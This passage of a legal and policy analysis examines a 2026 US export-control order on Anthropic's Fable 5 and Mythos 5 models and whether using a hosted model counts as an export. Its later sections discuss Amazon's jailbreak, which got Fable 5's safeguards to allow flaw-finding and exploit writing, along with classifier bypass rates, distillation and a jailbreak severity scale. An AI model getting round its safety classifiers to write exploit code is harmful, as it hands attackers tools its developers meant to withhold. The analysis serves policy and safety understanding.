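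A whole model is harder to fit into the definition of technology. A running model is more like a machine than like information about how to build or operate one. A model can produce such information, but so can a consultant, and nobody would classify a consultant as technology. To classify Fable 5 as technology, Commerce would have to name some other item that people need Fable 5 to develop, produce or use.

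Commerce could instead try to classify the model as software, which BIS defines as a collection of programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". The code that runs the weights fits this definition well enough, though the weights themselves are numbers rather than instructions. But classifying the model as software would weaken the order inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer executes.

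A control on a named model also does not cover other models with the same abilities, including one that a rival trains on the named model's answers. It may not cover the next version either. BIS notes that modifying the design of an existing item creates a new item, so if Anthropic had retrained the model in late June and sold it as Fable 5.1, it could have argued that the letter did not apply. That argument would probably have gained Anthropic very little, since Lutnick could have sent another letter the same day.

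The control covers far more than dangerous uses. A Canadian needs the same license to ask Fable 5 for help planning a dinner as for help breaking into a bank.

### The answers

Rozenshtein suggests avoiding some of these difficulties by treating individual answers as technology. Suppose a user abroad asks how to write a program that slips past antivirus software and copies files from someone else's computer. The EAR category "intrusion software" covers programs designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's defenses and then extract data or run outside commands. An answer explaining how to build one is arguably information necessary for developing an item the EAR cover. Nobody would need to argue about whether the user had received the technology, because the answer would be on the user's screen.

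A control on answers would apply only to foreign persons who received help developing or using a controlled item. It would not cover a dinner plan, but it would also miss dangerous answers that don't involve that kind of help, such as a convincing email to trick an employee into revealing a password.

Amazon's finding shows how hard the line would be to draw. The exploit code Fable 5 wrote is at least close to the EAR's definition of intrusion software. A list of flaws is just as useful to the engineer who has to repair them, and BIS has a separate definition of "vulnerability disclosure" for reporting flaws to the people responsible for fixing them. The same answer might therefore deserve different treatment depending on who asked, and the model often can't identify the user.

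Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick did not write his order this way. He named two models but did not mention individual outputs or any controlled item that those outputs might help someone build. The essay adds that the outputs did not yet exist when he wrote the order. At most he was restricting potential access to them, and BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release.

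The first objection seems decisive against reading this theory into the June letter, but it does not rule out a future order that forbids a developer to help foreign persons with intrusion software. Such an order would be much narrower, but it would depend on classifiers to separate forbidden answers from permitted ones, and officials believed that Amazon had just shown those classifiers to be unreliable. Rozenshtein therefore thinks the government would have to defend a blanket ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards were insufficient.

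### Whether Fable 5 was "published"

Another possible argument for Anthropic was that the EAR did not apply to Fable 5 at all. Section 734.7 excludes already published technology and software from the regulations. Harvard Law Review calls this a "plausible out" for Anthropic and describes the exclusion as covering widely disseminated software.

*§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets a stricter test. The public must be able to get the material "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include library collections, open conferences, websites anyone can visit, and subscriptions available to any individual who wants to buy the information.

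The exclusion for published material probably does not cover Fable 5, even though the model was on general sale. Anthropic could argue that a scientific journal also keeps its articles on its own servers and charges for access, and that those articles still count as published. But journal subscribers receive the articles and can pass them on, whereas Fable 5 subscribers never receive the model. Anthropic also bars users in China and tries to stop customers from training rival models on its models' answers. It has no serious argument that the exclusion covers Mythos 5, which it offered only to selected partners.

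If an individual answer from Fable 5 repeats something from a public textbook, that information was already outside the EAR. An original answer to one customer is not yet published, but it could become so if the customer posted it online for everyone to read.

An open-weight model would have a much better claim than Fable 5 to exemption as published material, even if it were equally good at hacking and had no safeguards. The government could change the rules to control such models. BIS has kept some published material under control, including certain encryption software and files that let a computer-controlled machine tool make parts of a gun. As of August 2026, section 734.7 had no similar exception for AI models.

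### Who was a foreign person

Lutnick's worldwide requirement covered places as well as people, which many summaries of the order missed.

According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a "foreign person" is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a "protected individual", a category that includes refugees and people granted asylum. The term also covers foreign governments, international organizations, and companies and other groups that are not incorporated in the United States or organized to do business there. Ownership does not matter, so a Chinese company's American subsidiary is not a foreign person, but the subsidiary's Chinese engineers on work visas are.

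Anthropic and most of the press wrote of "foreign nationals". BIS treats that term as a synonym for "foreign person", but in ordinary English it means any citizen of another country. That includes a German with a green card, whom the EAR treat like an American, so the legal category is narrower than most readers of the news would have assumed.

The government's case is strongest for a foreign person whose job gives her access to the weights, such as an Anthropic engineer in San Francisco on a work visa. The EAR treat a release to her as an export to her most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so if she was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen, she counts as Canadian. Her country could normally decide whether her employer needs a license, but it made no difference here because Lutnick's order covered every country.

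A Chinese citizen with a green card is not a foreign person, so the order did not stop him from using either model at work in the United States. If he logged in from a hotel in Toronto, the order would restrict his access, as it would for a US citizen living in Paris.

She is not a foreign person either, wherever she lives. Anthropic described the order as a ban on access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", and on that description she could have kept her account. But Paris is a foreign destination, so if answering her questions counts as exporting the model to France, Anthropic needed a license to serve her regardless of her citizenship.

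A foreign student in Boston is in the opposite position, because she is in the United States but is a foreign person. Unlike the engineer, she sees only the model's answers. The order covers her only if letting her use the model counts as releasing it to her, which is the most disputed point in the case. If the United States had granted her asylum, she would be a protected individual and the order would not cover her.

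The order also affects American companies with staff in Canada, such as Legion. Legion is not a foreign person, and Anthropic could lawfully serve its US office. The order covers Legion's Canadian employees in Toronto on two grounds: they are foreign persons, and they are abroad. It covers an American in the same office only because of the location. If a Canadian employee transferred to the US office on a work visa, the order would still apply to him.

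### Why Americans lost access too

To keep Fable 5 running for everyone the order did not cover, Anthropic would have needed immigration documents from a great many people and some way of knowing who was at the keyboard. An email address and a credit card number do not show a customer's citizenship. An internet address gives a rough location, which would have helped Anthropic block the American in Paris but not the student in Boston. Even a passport would not have been enough, because the engineer's colleague has a Chinese passport and a green card.

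Business customers were harder still. Many of them connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, so Anthropic may know which company is paying but not which employee typed the question. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies that foreign employees, contractors or affiliates might be using the models indirectly, through internal tools and automated agents. It advised them to trace every such connection, including those through other providers' platforms. A company might need days to do that for its own systems, but Anthropic had to comply at once.

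Anthropic could still lawfully have served an American organization that certified that all its users were citizens, permanent residents or protected individuals in the United States. According to Mayer Brown, the company said only that it could not separate out foreign persons "on short notice". Reddie remarks in passing that shutting down the models "may also serve a political purpose", presumably because American customers were then affected by an order about foreigners. He offers no evidence of this. The threat of prosecution is enough to explain why Anthropic shut the models down on the first night, but it explains less well why they were still down in the second week, at least for large customers that already keep records of their employees' immigration status.

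### The June 26 exemption

On June 26, Lutnick eased the order for Mythos 5 by exempting the organizations listed in Annex A and, in wording quoted by Axios, "their foreign national employees". Anthropic no longer had to find out which employees of these organizations were foreign nationals, only whether the organization was on the list.

Anthropic described the recipients as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. It had not needed a license to supply them in the United States, because American organizations are not foreign persons. The exemption mattered legally for the recipients' foreign staff and for any use abroad. In practice, because Anthropic had blocked everyone's access, Annex A became a list of the customers the government had approved.

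Lutnick wrote "employees", which leaves some doubt about whether foreign contractors at listed companies also qualified. Of the five people above, only the engineer certainly benefited, because Lutnick explicitly exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. The student gained nothing. The Canadian staff and the American in Paris would have gained access only to Mythos 5, and only if their employers were on the list.

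The exemption covered only Mythos 5, the version without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic's foreign engineers could therefore work with it again, but they still needed a license to use Fable 5, the version whose safeguards the government wanted Anthropic to repair.

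## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

When a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the server and only text crosses the border. Lutnick could require a license for that exchange only if it was an export. If it wasn't, Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving customers abroad, and his order did little more than keep the company's foreign engineers away from the weights.

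### Export, release and deemed export

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines exports to include "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States" in any manner, so emailing a blueprint to Toronto counts as much as mailing one. The definition also covers deemed exports, which happen inside the country when someone releases or otherwise transfers technology or source code to a foreign person.

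BIS applies its deemed-export rule to source code, the text that programmers write, but not to object code, the version that a computer runs. A company in Boston can therefore give a foreign employee a working copy of a program but may need a license to show her the source code. Sending the same working copy to Toronto is an ordinary export, because the exclusion for object code applies only inside the United States.

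BIS also treats transferring the registration, control or ownership of certain spacecraft to foreigners as an export, even if the spacecraft stays where it is. So BIS knew how to write a rule for transfers of control in which nothing crosses a border, but Section 734.13 has no such rule for a model used remotely.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016) defines two ways to release technology or source code. A foreign person may inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology or code, or someone may exchange the technology or code with a foreign person in speech or writing. An engineer who shows a foreign visitor a controlled design on a screen has released it, even if the visitor leaves without a copy.

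Lutnick relied on both kinds of export. Harvard Law Review reports that his letter covered "sending or taking" the models out of the country and the "release of the model" to foreign nationals. When he eased the controls on Mythos 5 two weeks later, he exempted approved organizations' foreign employees from the license requirement. The exemption, which Reddie quotes, covered "deemed exports and reexports". Most of those employees would see only the model's answers, so Lutnick apparently thought that seeing them counted as a release.

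### The government's argument

Mayer Brown observes that the June 12 letter seems to assume that BIS already has power over remote access. A lawyer defending the order in court would have had to argue for that power, probably along these lines:

1. Fable 5 is controlled technology.
2. When Fable 5 answers a prompt, it reveals that technology to the user.
3. Revealing controlled technology to a foreign person is an export.
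4. BIS can therefore require a license before a foreign person uses Fable 5.

The argument works only if "technology" means the same thing throughout. If it means the weights, which are probably technology under the EAR, then an answer about Canadian tax law reveals nothing controlled, because it doesn't show the user any weights. If it means the information in the answers, then every answer reveals technology in a loose sense, but very few contain anything that BIS controls, and only those few would require a license. The government needs a third meaning, the running model as a whole, which is the hardest to fit into the EAR's definition of technology.

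Whether revealing controlled technology counts as exporting it is a much easier question. For a foreign person in the United States, the deemed-export rule covers this almost word for word. For a user in Toronto, the government would rely on the rule about transmissions out of the country, which a written answer containing controlled technology would satisfy.

Most exports don't require a license. For Anthropic to have needed one, some rule had to require it, and Lutnick's letter was supposed to do that. If both of the letter's legal grounds failed, Anthropic would not have needed a license even for something that was plainly an export. The letter also doesn't apply to an ordinary conversation if the answers don't reveal the model, because the conversation then isn't an export of the model.

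### What BIS told cloud companies

BIS had already answered similar questions in three advisory opinions, which are letters replying to companies that ask how the rules apply to them. All three answers were favorable to the companies.

The first concerned a company that rented out computing capacity over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that this service was not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". It added that the provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality, which Anthropic would have needed to do in June 2026.

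BIS attached some exceptions. If the provider sent customers controlled software, or gave them non-public manuals, instructions or consulting on how to use the service, it would be exporting those things. An American who knowingly helps with certain foreign missile, chemical or biological weapons work needs a license even if the help is purely a service. "Knowingly" includes being aware of a high probability that the help will support such work.

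The 2009 opinion fits Anthropic less well than critics of the order suggest. The customers in that case supplied their own data, and the company could not see what programs they were running. Anthropic supplies the program and monitors the conversation for misuse, and its model writes the answer. These are large differences, and BIS warned that any change in the facts might change the obligations.

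The opinion also leaves a gap over who exports the results. BIS reasoned that the provider is not the exporter because the customer benefits most from sending the results abroad. But it also wrote that a customer outside the United States cannot be the exporter, because an exporter has to be in the United States. Read literally, this means that nobody has exported the output when an American server sends it to a customer in Toronto. The gap may have seemed harmless when the output was the customer's own processed data, but it is much more worrying when the output is a working exploit that the customer could not have written.

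In January 2011, BIS decided that a cloud company did not need deemed-export licenses for its foreign network administrators, who might see controlled technology that customers had stored on its servers. BIS reasoned that the company was not an exporter. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) calls this a mistake, because a person who shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague makes a deemed export even if he exports nothing in the ordinary sense. That objection seems right. The opinion is of little use to Anthropic anyway, since the company's foreign engineers handle its own weights rather than customers' files. *Cloud Computing* (Braverman and Wong, 2013) points out that BIS expressly did not address other foreign employees in different circumstances.

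The opinion closest to Fable 5 is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (November 2014). A company had asked about a "cloud-based storefront", where customers use all of a program's features online without downloading it. The customer sends data to an American server, which processes it and returns the results. The opinion concluded that no software had left the country. Even foreign government users of restricted encryption software needed no license, as long as the software stayed on a server in the United States.

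If Fable 5 is software, the BIS opinion is close to a complete defense against the order. But BIS also wrote in that opinion that "there may be export of technology in this context". The government would therefore much rather treat the model as technology, but it would then have difficulty saying which technology an ordinary answer reveals.

Latham & Watkins cautions in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) that these opinions are specific to their facts and were never a complete set of rules for the cloud. The firm also credits the 2014 opinion with letting online software businesses grow without treating each customer interaction as a possible export. According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied widely on all three, and in late June 2026 BIS still had them on its website. An agency can reinterpret its rules, but doing so in a private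 letter to one company, effective the same evening, is harder to defend while the old advice remains online for everyone else.

### What it takes to reveal technology

In *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that an inspection is a "release" only if it actually reveals technology. Briefly seeing a piece of equipment may not be enough, since the viewer may learn nothing about how to make it. "Theoretical or potential access" is not a release either, because by definition it reveals nothing. Some commenters wanted the regulation to say "actually", but BIS thought the meaning was clear without it.

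This is strong evidence against treating a Fable 5 account as a release of Fable 5. A user who chats with the model for a year sees what it can do but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. A Fable 5 password lets the user query the model without giving access to its weights, so the BIS rule on passwords doesn't seem to cover it. Under that rule, a password is "access information", and a company that gives one to a foreign person, knowing that this will lead to a release of technology, is treated as if it had released the technology itself.

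BIS wrote in 2016 that the EAR generally do not control services as such, but do control exports of technology and software whether or not a service is involved. A consultant who emails a controlled design to a client abroad has exported it, even if the client was billed for advice. If Fable 5 sent the same design, Anthropic's lawyers could not rely only on the argument that the company sells a service.

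In the 2016 rule, BIS also decided that if a hacker breaks into a database and takes controlled technology, the hacker caused the release and the database's owner did not. Anthropic could argue by analogy that a customer who jailbreaks Fable 5 to get forbidden code is responsible for the output. The analogy is imperfect because Anthropic's own system writes the code, whereas the database owner only stored the technology. It would also get weaker once Anthropic had reviewed Amazon's finding, since BIS can still hold the owner liable if it knew the release would happen.

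Harvard Law Review also compares using a hosted model to receiving object code. With slow, difficult work, a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from a finished program. BIS still lets companies give object code to foreign persons in the United States. The essay argues that if the chance of reverse engineering doesn't make that a release, the chance of learning about a model from its answers shouldn't make using the model one either. A Fable 5 user also has less to work with than someone given object code, who has the whole program.

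This is a good argument when the user is inside the United States, though Commerce could reply that BIS wrote an express exclusion for object code but not for AI models. The comparison doesn't help Anthropic defend serving the customer in Toronto, because sending object code abroad is an export. Anthropic would have to argue more simply that it didn't send him the model in any form.

### Copying a model through its answers

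The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which a developer sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If that works well enough, a rival can gain much of the original's ability without obtaining the weights, so a control that applied only to the weights would not protect that ability. Reddie describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology", and distillation can turn that access into something close to possession.

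Some evidence suggests that this concern influenced the order. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that a worry underlying the single-source report about a China-linked group and Mythos was that an adversary could distill or reverse-engineer the model.

There is better evidence that rivals have tried to copy American models than of how well they succeeded. A Harvard Law Review essay cites Anthropic's repeated warnings that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted capabilities by systematically querying its models. Anthropic can see its own traffic, so it is well placed to notice thousands of accounts asking suspiciously similar questions. But it also competes with these laboratories and has an obvious interest in attributing their progress to copying. Anthropic can see from its logs what a rival asked, but not how much of the rival's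 later improvement came from the answers and how much from its own research. The essay includes no measurement of how close any copy came to the original.

The case is even weaker for Fable 5. The model had been on sale for three days when the letter arrived, and its classifiers were meant to catch distillation requests. Those classifiers may not be very good, but a government basing its case on distillation would have needed evidence that they were failing. Amazon's finding concerned whether Fable 5 would help with software vulnerabilities, not distillation.

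Even if distillation works extremely well, it fits the definition of release rather badly. The rival's model has its own weights, which may look nothing like Fable 5's. The rival has learned how Fable 5 behaves and could take a great deal of business from its developer, but it has not been shown Fable 5's weights. To treat distillation as a release, Commerce would have to say that a sufficiently good imitation of a technology counts as the technology.

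A court might accept that using a hosted model is an export when a customer collects ten million answers to train a model, but that is much harder to accept when a customer asks one question about tax law. If the worry is mass copying, the obvious control is to require a license for bulk access, or for supplying anyone the company knows is training a competing model. Lutnick instead required a license for every foreign user. To justify that, he would need to show that Anthropic couldn't tell the copiers from other users, which concerns the quality of Anthropic's monitoring rather than the definition of an export.

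### When an answer is itself an export

Most of these objections do not defeat the narrower theory Rozenshtein suggested, because it depends on what the answers contain, not on whether they reveal the model. When a foreign client asks how to build a controlled item and the model explains it, the explanation is a written exchange of technology. BIS's opinions support this. In 2009 it counted instructions and consulting as technology when they taught customers to use a service, and in 2014 it left open the possibility that technology could be exported through online software.

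Commerce had another narrow option in the controls on Americans who support weapons work. These controls apply to services, so the government doesn't have to prove that anything was exported. Since BIS's January 2021 rule, they have also covered support for foreign military intelligence services. Commerce could have used them to forbid Anthropic to help the GRU and avoided the dispute about release, but they would not have justified cutting off a software developer in Toronto.

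### What Congress's conduct suggests

On January 12, 2026, five months before the letter, the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for a bill to give BIS power over remote access. The House had passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51–0. A bipartisan group of senators introduced a companion bill in December 2025. In August 2026 the House bill was still with the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*.

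The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would add "remote access" to ECRA alongside exports, reexports and transfers. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access, over a network, to an item in another location, if the Secretary of Commerce finds that using the item could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. With such a finding, a foreign person's use of Fable 5 over a network would count as remote access even if the user received no technology, provided the model was an item under US jurisdiction. The model could at least qualify as software.

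Congress seems to have been considering the bill because BIS lacked the power to control remote access. Lawler told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record. Dave McCormick, one of the Senate sponsors, said in a statement quoted by Latham & Watkins that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when bad actors train AI on advanced chips remotely. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access.

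The government could answer that the bill only confirms a power BIS already had. Gabe Amo, the Democrat who managed the debate for his party, said that the law does not "explicitly" cover remote access, but it may still do so implicitly. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the bill "makes it clear" that cloud computing falls under export control law. Legislators often pass laws to remove doubt, and the views of House members in 2026 are weak evidence of what Congress meant when it wrote ECRA in 2018. The bill has also passed only one chamber, so it hasn't changed existing law.

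The first reading is still the better one. It agrees with what BIS told companies for years, and legislators kept describing a gap after Lutnick's letter had supposedly shown there wasn't one. On June 26, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5, Moolenaar and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer introduced another bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports their complaint that current controls restrict the sale of advanced chips but don't adequately address renting them.

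The sponsors were mostly thinking about chips, so their remarks don't settle what they would want for a chatbot. But one supporter, Michael Baumgartner of Washington, gave the House the example of foreigners using tools designed for offensive cyber operations. Officials later had a similar fear about Mythos.

Passing the bill would not have fully validated the June order. The new power would not cover an American living in Paris, who is not a foreign person, but Lutnick's worldwide requirement did. The bill also leaves section 4817, one of his two legal grounds, unchanged. He would have had to find the power elsewhere in the amended statute, and Latham & Watkins expects BIS would first need to write regulations specifying which items and users it meant to control.

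### The November rule on chips in data centers

Without waiting for Congress, BIS issued a rule on November 16, 2026 that restricts some remote access to advanced American chips. A company in Shenzhen that can't buy these chips has been able to rent time on them in, say, a Malaysian data center. Under the rule, anyone exporting such chips needs a license if they know that the data center will supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

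BIS attached this license requirement to the shipment of chips to Malaysia, which everyone agrees is an export, and made it depend on the service the buyer plans to run on them. It did not declare that the Shenzhen company receives an export whenever it logs in. BIS had used a similar method in January, when a rule in the Federal Register made certain chip sales to China conditional on the recipient screening its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

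Controls on chips can also restrict the services that run on them. The rule covers transfers within a foreign country, and since 2016 BIS has defined these to include a change in an item's end use. A Malaysian data center that already has its chips might therefore need a license before taking on a large Chinese customer, even though no hardware moves. In practice, this is close to licensing the service, but BIS can do it only because the chips came from the United States and stayed under American jurisdiction.

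When Anthropic runs Fable 5 on a server in the United States, by contrast, no chips or weights go abroad, so BIS has no earlier shipment to attach a condition to. The November method would work if Anthropic sent the weights to a foreign data center, because BIS could then license the transfer and consider whom the data center served.

Wiley's lawyers think the rule narrows the old cloud exception but keeps it, which makes the June letter look more isolated. If BIS believed it could treat remote use as an export, it could have required data centers to get licenses to serve Chinese customers instead of regulating through the hardware. Agencies usually prefer the legal ground they are least likely to lose on, so the choice isn't an admission that BIS lacks that authority. But five months after the letter, BIS wrote a general rule about remote access and still relied on the physical chip.

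### Four hard cases

The dispute leaves three ways to apply export law to a hosted model. The June letter implies that any use by a foreign person is an export. Under the narrowest reading, only handing over the weights or code counts. As a middle course, Commerce could judge each answer by whether it contains controlled technology. This fits the current regulations best, because BIS has always controlled technical advice and before June had never treated using a program on someone else's server as receiving the program.

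In the table below, fine-tuning through an interface means that a customer uploads examples and the provider uses them to train an adapted version of the model. The customer can use that version, but its weights stay with the provider. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, and may deliver a finished program. If the program itself is a controlled item, sending it to a client abroad is an export under any theory. The table assumes that the foreign person is outside the United States, that the weights are controlled and not published, and that some license requirement applies.

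| Case | Any use is an export | Each answer judged by its content | Only a transfer of weights or code counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading the weights | License needed | License needed, because the weights are themselves technology | License needed |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | License needed | No license for the training itself; later answers may need one | No license while the adapted weights stay on the provider's server |
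| An ordinary chat about a dinner menu | License needed | No license | No license |
| An agent writing exploit code for a foreign client | License needed | License needed if the code, or the explanation that comes with it, is controlled | No license for using the agent, but delivering controlled code needs one |

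## Whether the security finding justified the order

Even if Commerce had the power to license conversations with Fable 5, officials still needed a good reason to use that power on June 12. The reason they gave was Amazon's finding. Nobody in the government has published the full argument, but it has to run roughly like this:

1. The bypass gave users abilities they could not get from other tools.
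2. Hostile intelligence services would have used those abilities.
3. Cutting off foreign persons would deny them the abilities.
4. The security gained was worth more than the harm to everyone else.

Most of the public dispute was about whether the abilities were new. Doubt about whether the order could keep anyone from getting them is at least as serious an objection to it.

### What the bypass unlocked

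Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find software flaws and write one exploit despite its safeguards. Anthropic showed their paper to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who created the Pentagon's first program for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that some of the test material was open-source code with publicly known flaws, and the rest was new code in which the researchers had planted flaws. The researchers gave the same material to Mythos and to Opus, a weaker Anthropic model that the government never restricted.

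Anthropic then tried the tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the single exploit reproduced it, even the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but anyone with the report could repeat them. Some of the officials involved seem to have reached the same conclusion. In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis cites a New York Times report that they later regarded Amazon's report as misleading because GPT-5.5 has the capabilities it flagged.

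The replication is much weaker evidence about what other people could have done with the bypass. Known and planted flaws are easy targets, and if a small model can handle them, the test can't show how much better Fable 5 is. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so an official could reasonably ask what the technique would have produced on a hard, undiscovered flaw in a bank's software. That can't be determined from the published descriptions of Amazon's work.

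The government seems to have been judging the model behind the safeguards, and Amazon's finding seems to have mattered because it showed that the safeguards could fail. Nolan reports an administration official's explanation that other models escaped controls because they did not exceed the level of capability Mythos had reached. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials also had a report from a second researcher, and concluded that if Americans could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

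The National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly saw the finding early, though Christakis notes a report that it took no part in the decision. The agency has not published an assessment, so outsiders can't tell how much of Fable 5's protection it thought an attacker could remove.

The main issue is that getting past one safeguard on easy tasks is far from turning Fable 5 into Mythos. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Fable 5 could write a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a flaw is real, but only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack. He said that nobody could hand Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel and ask for every security bug, and that Amazon wasn't claiming otherwise. Anthropic said that testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent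 thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, but that somebody probably would find one eventually.

Officials could justify a short pause on the grounds that the banking system was at risk and they could not wait for proof. But Anthropic said publicly on Friday evening that other models could find the same flaws, and checking this should have taken hours. The precautionary case weakened each day the controls stayed in place after that.

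### Who had an interest in which answer

Anthropic had an interest in calling the finding minor. Herrera and Nolan report that it had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to list its shares. But it also benefited from Mythos appearing powerful, and James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, suspects that some of its warnings were public relations. The company wrote in one post that Amazon's technique reached only routine defensive work and that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. Both claims can be true only if the safeguards held, so Anthropic had a strong reason to insist that they did.

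Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a shutdown, which makes it more believable that its researchers thought the problem was real. But it also competes with Anthropic. Jassy was worried about every company's frontier models, which is a poor argument for restricting only one company's.

The government had been fighting Anthropic for months, and officials had strong reason to defend their unprecedented use of export controls. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to the company raised "serious questions" about officials' motives.

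Moussouris is the most useful outside witness, but Anthropic chose her. In an Atlantic interview quoted by Willison (2026), she said the company wasn't paying her. She sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and spent years negotiating to keep export controls away from defensive security work, so her conclusion is unsurprising. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), the administration responded by describing her as a "radical Democrat", which doesn't address what she said about the code.

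PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reported more than 120 signatures on the open letter that Stamos organized, and Axios counted nearly 150 by June 16. The signers wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws but not uniquely so, and that other models can replicate what alarmed the government. The signers are well placed to judge rival models because they use such models every day. Their letter is much weaker evidence about what Amazon found, because Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the paper when they signed. Stamos had at least spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute.

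### The new classifier and CAISI's test

Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior in the report and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was partly right. Anthropic trained a classifier that, by its own figures, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also admitted that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

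The 99 percent figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence about new ones. An attacker can also try the same technique repeatedly. If exactly one attempt in a hundred got through, and the attempts were independent, someone who tried a hundred times would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic responds that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Its monitoring should also detect someone making the same blocked request a hundred times.

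CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, so it had no motive to flatter the company. But the only public source for this assessment is a statement Anthropic published on the day the two sides settled, and it doesn't describe what CAISI tried or how often it succeeded.

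If the report of CAISI's view is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because Commerce's own specialists apparently thought the old safeguards were very strong, and those were the ones protecting Fable 5 on June 12. An official could coherently reply that very strong safeguards are not enough for a model this capable, but no repair could meet that standard. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials at one point insisted on guardrails nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can currently build.

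Anthropic's own rules also count somewhat against it. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should block. The list classes finding flaws that other models can also find as "low-risk dual use", which the classifiers often allow, and writing exploits as "high-risk dual use", which they should block. Amazon got Fable 5 to write an exploit. Moussouris describes the results as scripts for testing repairs, and Stamos calls them proofs of concept that security teams need. Those descriptions may be fair, but the safeguard still let through exploit code it was supposed to stop. Anthropic's claim that the failure gave attackers nothing new is stronger than its claim that the whole thing was routine defensive work.

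### Scoring the finding

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, for a finding that is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores:

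- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can score zero.

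If capability gain is zero, the finding is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

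Neither side has published a score for Amazon's finding. From what each has said, their answers would probably look like this:

| Criterion | Anthropic's case | The officials' case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker public models did the same | High, because the technique got past safeguards on a Mythos-class model |
| Breadth | Low, because it unlocked one narrow kind of behavior | Moderate or high, because it worked on several flaws and might work on other code |
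| Ease of weaponization | Low, because people had to do several steps by hand | High, because the prompting was simple |
| Discoverability | Low while Amazon kept the technique confidential | High, because others could easily stumble on it |
| Result | CJS-0 | Probably high or critical |

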